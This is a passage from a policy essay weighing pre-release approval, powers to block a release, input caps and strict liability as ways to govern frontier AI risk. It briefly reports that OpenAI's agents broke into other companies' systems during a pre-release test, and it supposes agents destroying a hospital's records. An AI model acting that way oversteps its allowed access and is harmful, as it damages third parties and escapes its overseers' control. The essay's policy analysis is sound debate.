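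Review would help most with the factual parts of the disagreement. In our example, an evaluator could examine whether safety work has been reducing the failures that matter, and so whether 1 point or 15 is the better forecast for the next ten years. But she might well conclude that the evidence supports any figure from 1 to 15, and the developer could then go ahead on its own estimate.

OpenAI has proposed a federal system in which a government centre would have to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the centre couldn't block a release, and that developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. An understaffed centre would, in effect, approve any model it didn't evaluate in time.

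### Requiring public approval

The MONITOR Act would reverse that default by barring developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. If the evidence was inconclusive or the regulator was slow, the model would remain unreleased. The Act comes closer than any other current proposal to Häggström's burden of proof.

A mere power to block models works differently, because officials have to act and may have to prove that a model is dangerous. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests, and said the government should be able to block or reverse a release that presents unacceptable risks. It also called for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. That concern is reasonable, since a regulator that can stop any model can also punish a company disliked by the politicians who oversee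 the regulator.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because regulators have learned a great deal from crashes about how aircraft fail, while there is no record of AI catastrophes to learn from. An AI regulator would have to rely on the same disputed estimates as everyone else. Lifland thinks the state of the science makes contested judgements unavoidable, but he still supports a power to block models because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public risks and benefits of their own work.

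This seems right, even if officials are no better at forecasting than companies. Someone has to decide how much worse it is to impose a risk than to fail to prevent one, and how cautious to be when reasonable estimates differ. The public is in danger whichever option is chosen, so a body that answers to the public has a better claim to make those decisions than a company does. A regulator's approval falls short of the democratic consent Häggström asks for, but it comes closer than a company's decision.

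Officials can also be too cautious. People will blame them if a system they approved causes a disaster, but seldom for deaths from a disease that a delayed system would have cured. On Bostrom's assumptions, such delays could cause a great many deaths. A regulator should therefore have to publish its estimate of the harm from waiting along with its estimate of AI risk.

Approving models one at a time can also let the total risk grow too large. Häggström points out that if a 2 per cent risk is acceptable for one model, it will presumably be acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's too. After 35 releases with an independent 2 per cent risk each, the chance of a catastrophe is about half. The risks may not be independent, and the total will be lower if models share the same flaws. Still, a regulator needs to limit the total risk over many releases as well as the risk from each model.

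Approval before release may also come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during a pre-release test. A law that applies only to release would not cover training or internal use, including the use of AI to build better AI. The SAFE AI draft would also have evaluators test models before internal deployment, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs to their development. The AI Futures Project prefers limits on inputs, such as a cap on the computing power used for AI research, to judging whether each model is safe enough. A cap doesn't require anyone to quantify a particular model's risk, though someone still has to decide where to set it.

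### Paying for outcomes

A developer could instead be free to trust its own estimate, provided it pays for the damage if the estimate is wrong. Many legal systems already impose strict liability for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, where the person who sets the charges pays for the damage even if she took every precaution. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that American courts should treat advanced AI the same way, because it creates risks that nobody can fully remove. The SAFE AI draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

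This proposal is the most fact-relative, since it depends on what happened and not on what the developer believed. It fits McMahan's view that the person who chose to take a gamble should bear its cost. It also helps victims whom negligence law might leave with nothing. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm other people. If a careful company's agents destroy a hospital's records, it seems fairer for the company to bear the loss than the hospital.

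Amodei disagrees and would apportion responsibility by fault. One argument for his view is that under strict liability, our developer pays if it launches and causes a catastrophe, but not if it waits and a pandemic kills people its system would have saved. Strict liability could therefore discourage a launch that would lower the total risk, although the prospect of profit usually encourages developers to launch.

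A more serious problem is that no company can pay for a catastrophe. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares went on sale at a valuation of 1.3 trillion dollars. If courts awarded 10 million dollars for each death, the company's entire value would cover 130,000 deaths. A disaster that killed a hundred million people would cost its shareholders no more than one that killed 130,000. Mowshowitz thinks that liability is vital but not enough alone because the incentives don't line up, and Amodei also says that it isn't enough to ensure safety.

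Liability is more useful for smaller accidents, which are also warnings. A company that has to pay whenever its agents break into someone else's computers has a reason to find out why they do it. Liability also fits the compromise that the evidence determines whether an act is permissible and the facts determine what its victims are owed. If a regulator approved a launch on good evidence and people got hurt, the developer should still owe them compensation, because they had no say in how good the evidence was.

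### Before any of the bills takes effect

Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI draft, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the aim is for Americans' safety never to depend "on a company's promise". At present, their safety largely depends on such promises. Hashim and colleagues note that the government could order an emergency halt to a model almost as soon as the draft became law, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months later. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028.

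Developers could accept the burden of proof without waiting for a law. Instead of promising to stop if it comes to believe it can't build AI safely, Anthropic could promise to train or deploy a more capable model only after independent evaluators had seen its evidence and agreed that waiting would be worse. It would have to show them how much it expects further safety work to reduce the risk, and how much danger people would face from other causes in the meantime. If the evaluators were divided, it would wait. The company could ask them to consider the danger that competitors might gain ground during the wait, but it would no longer be the only judge of how large that danger was.
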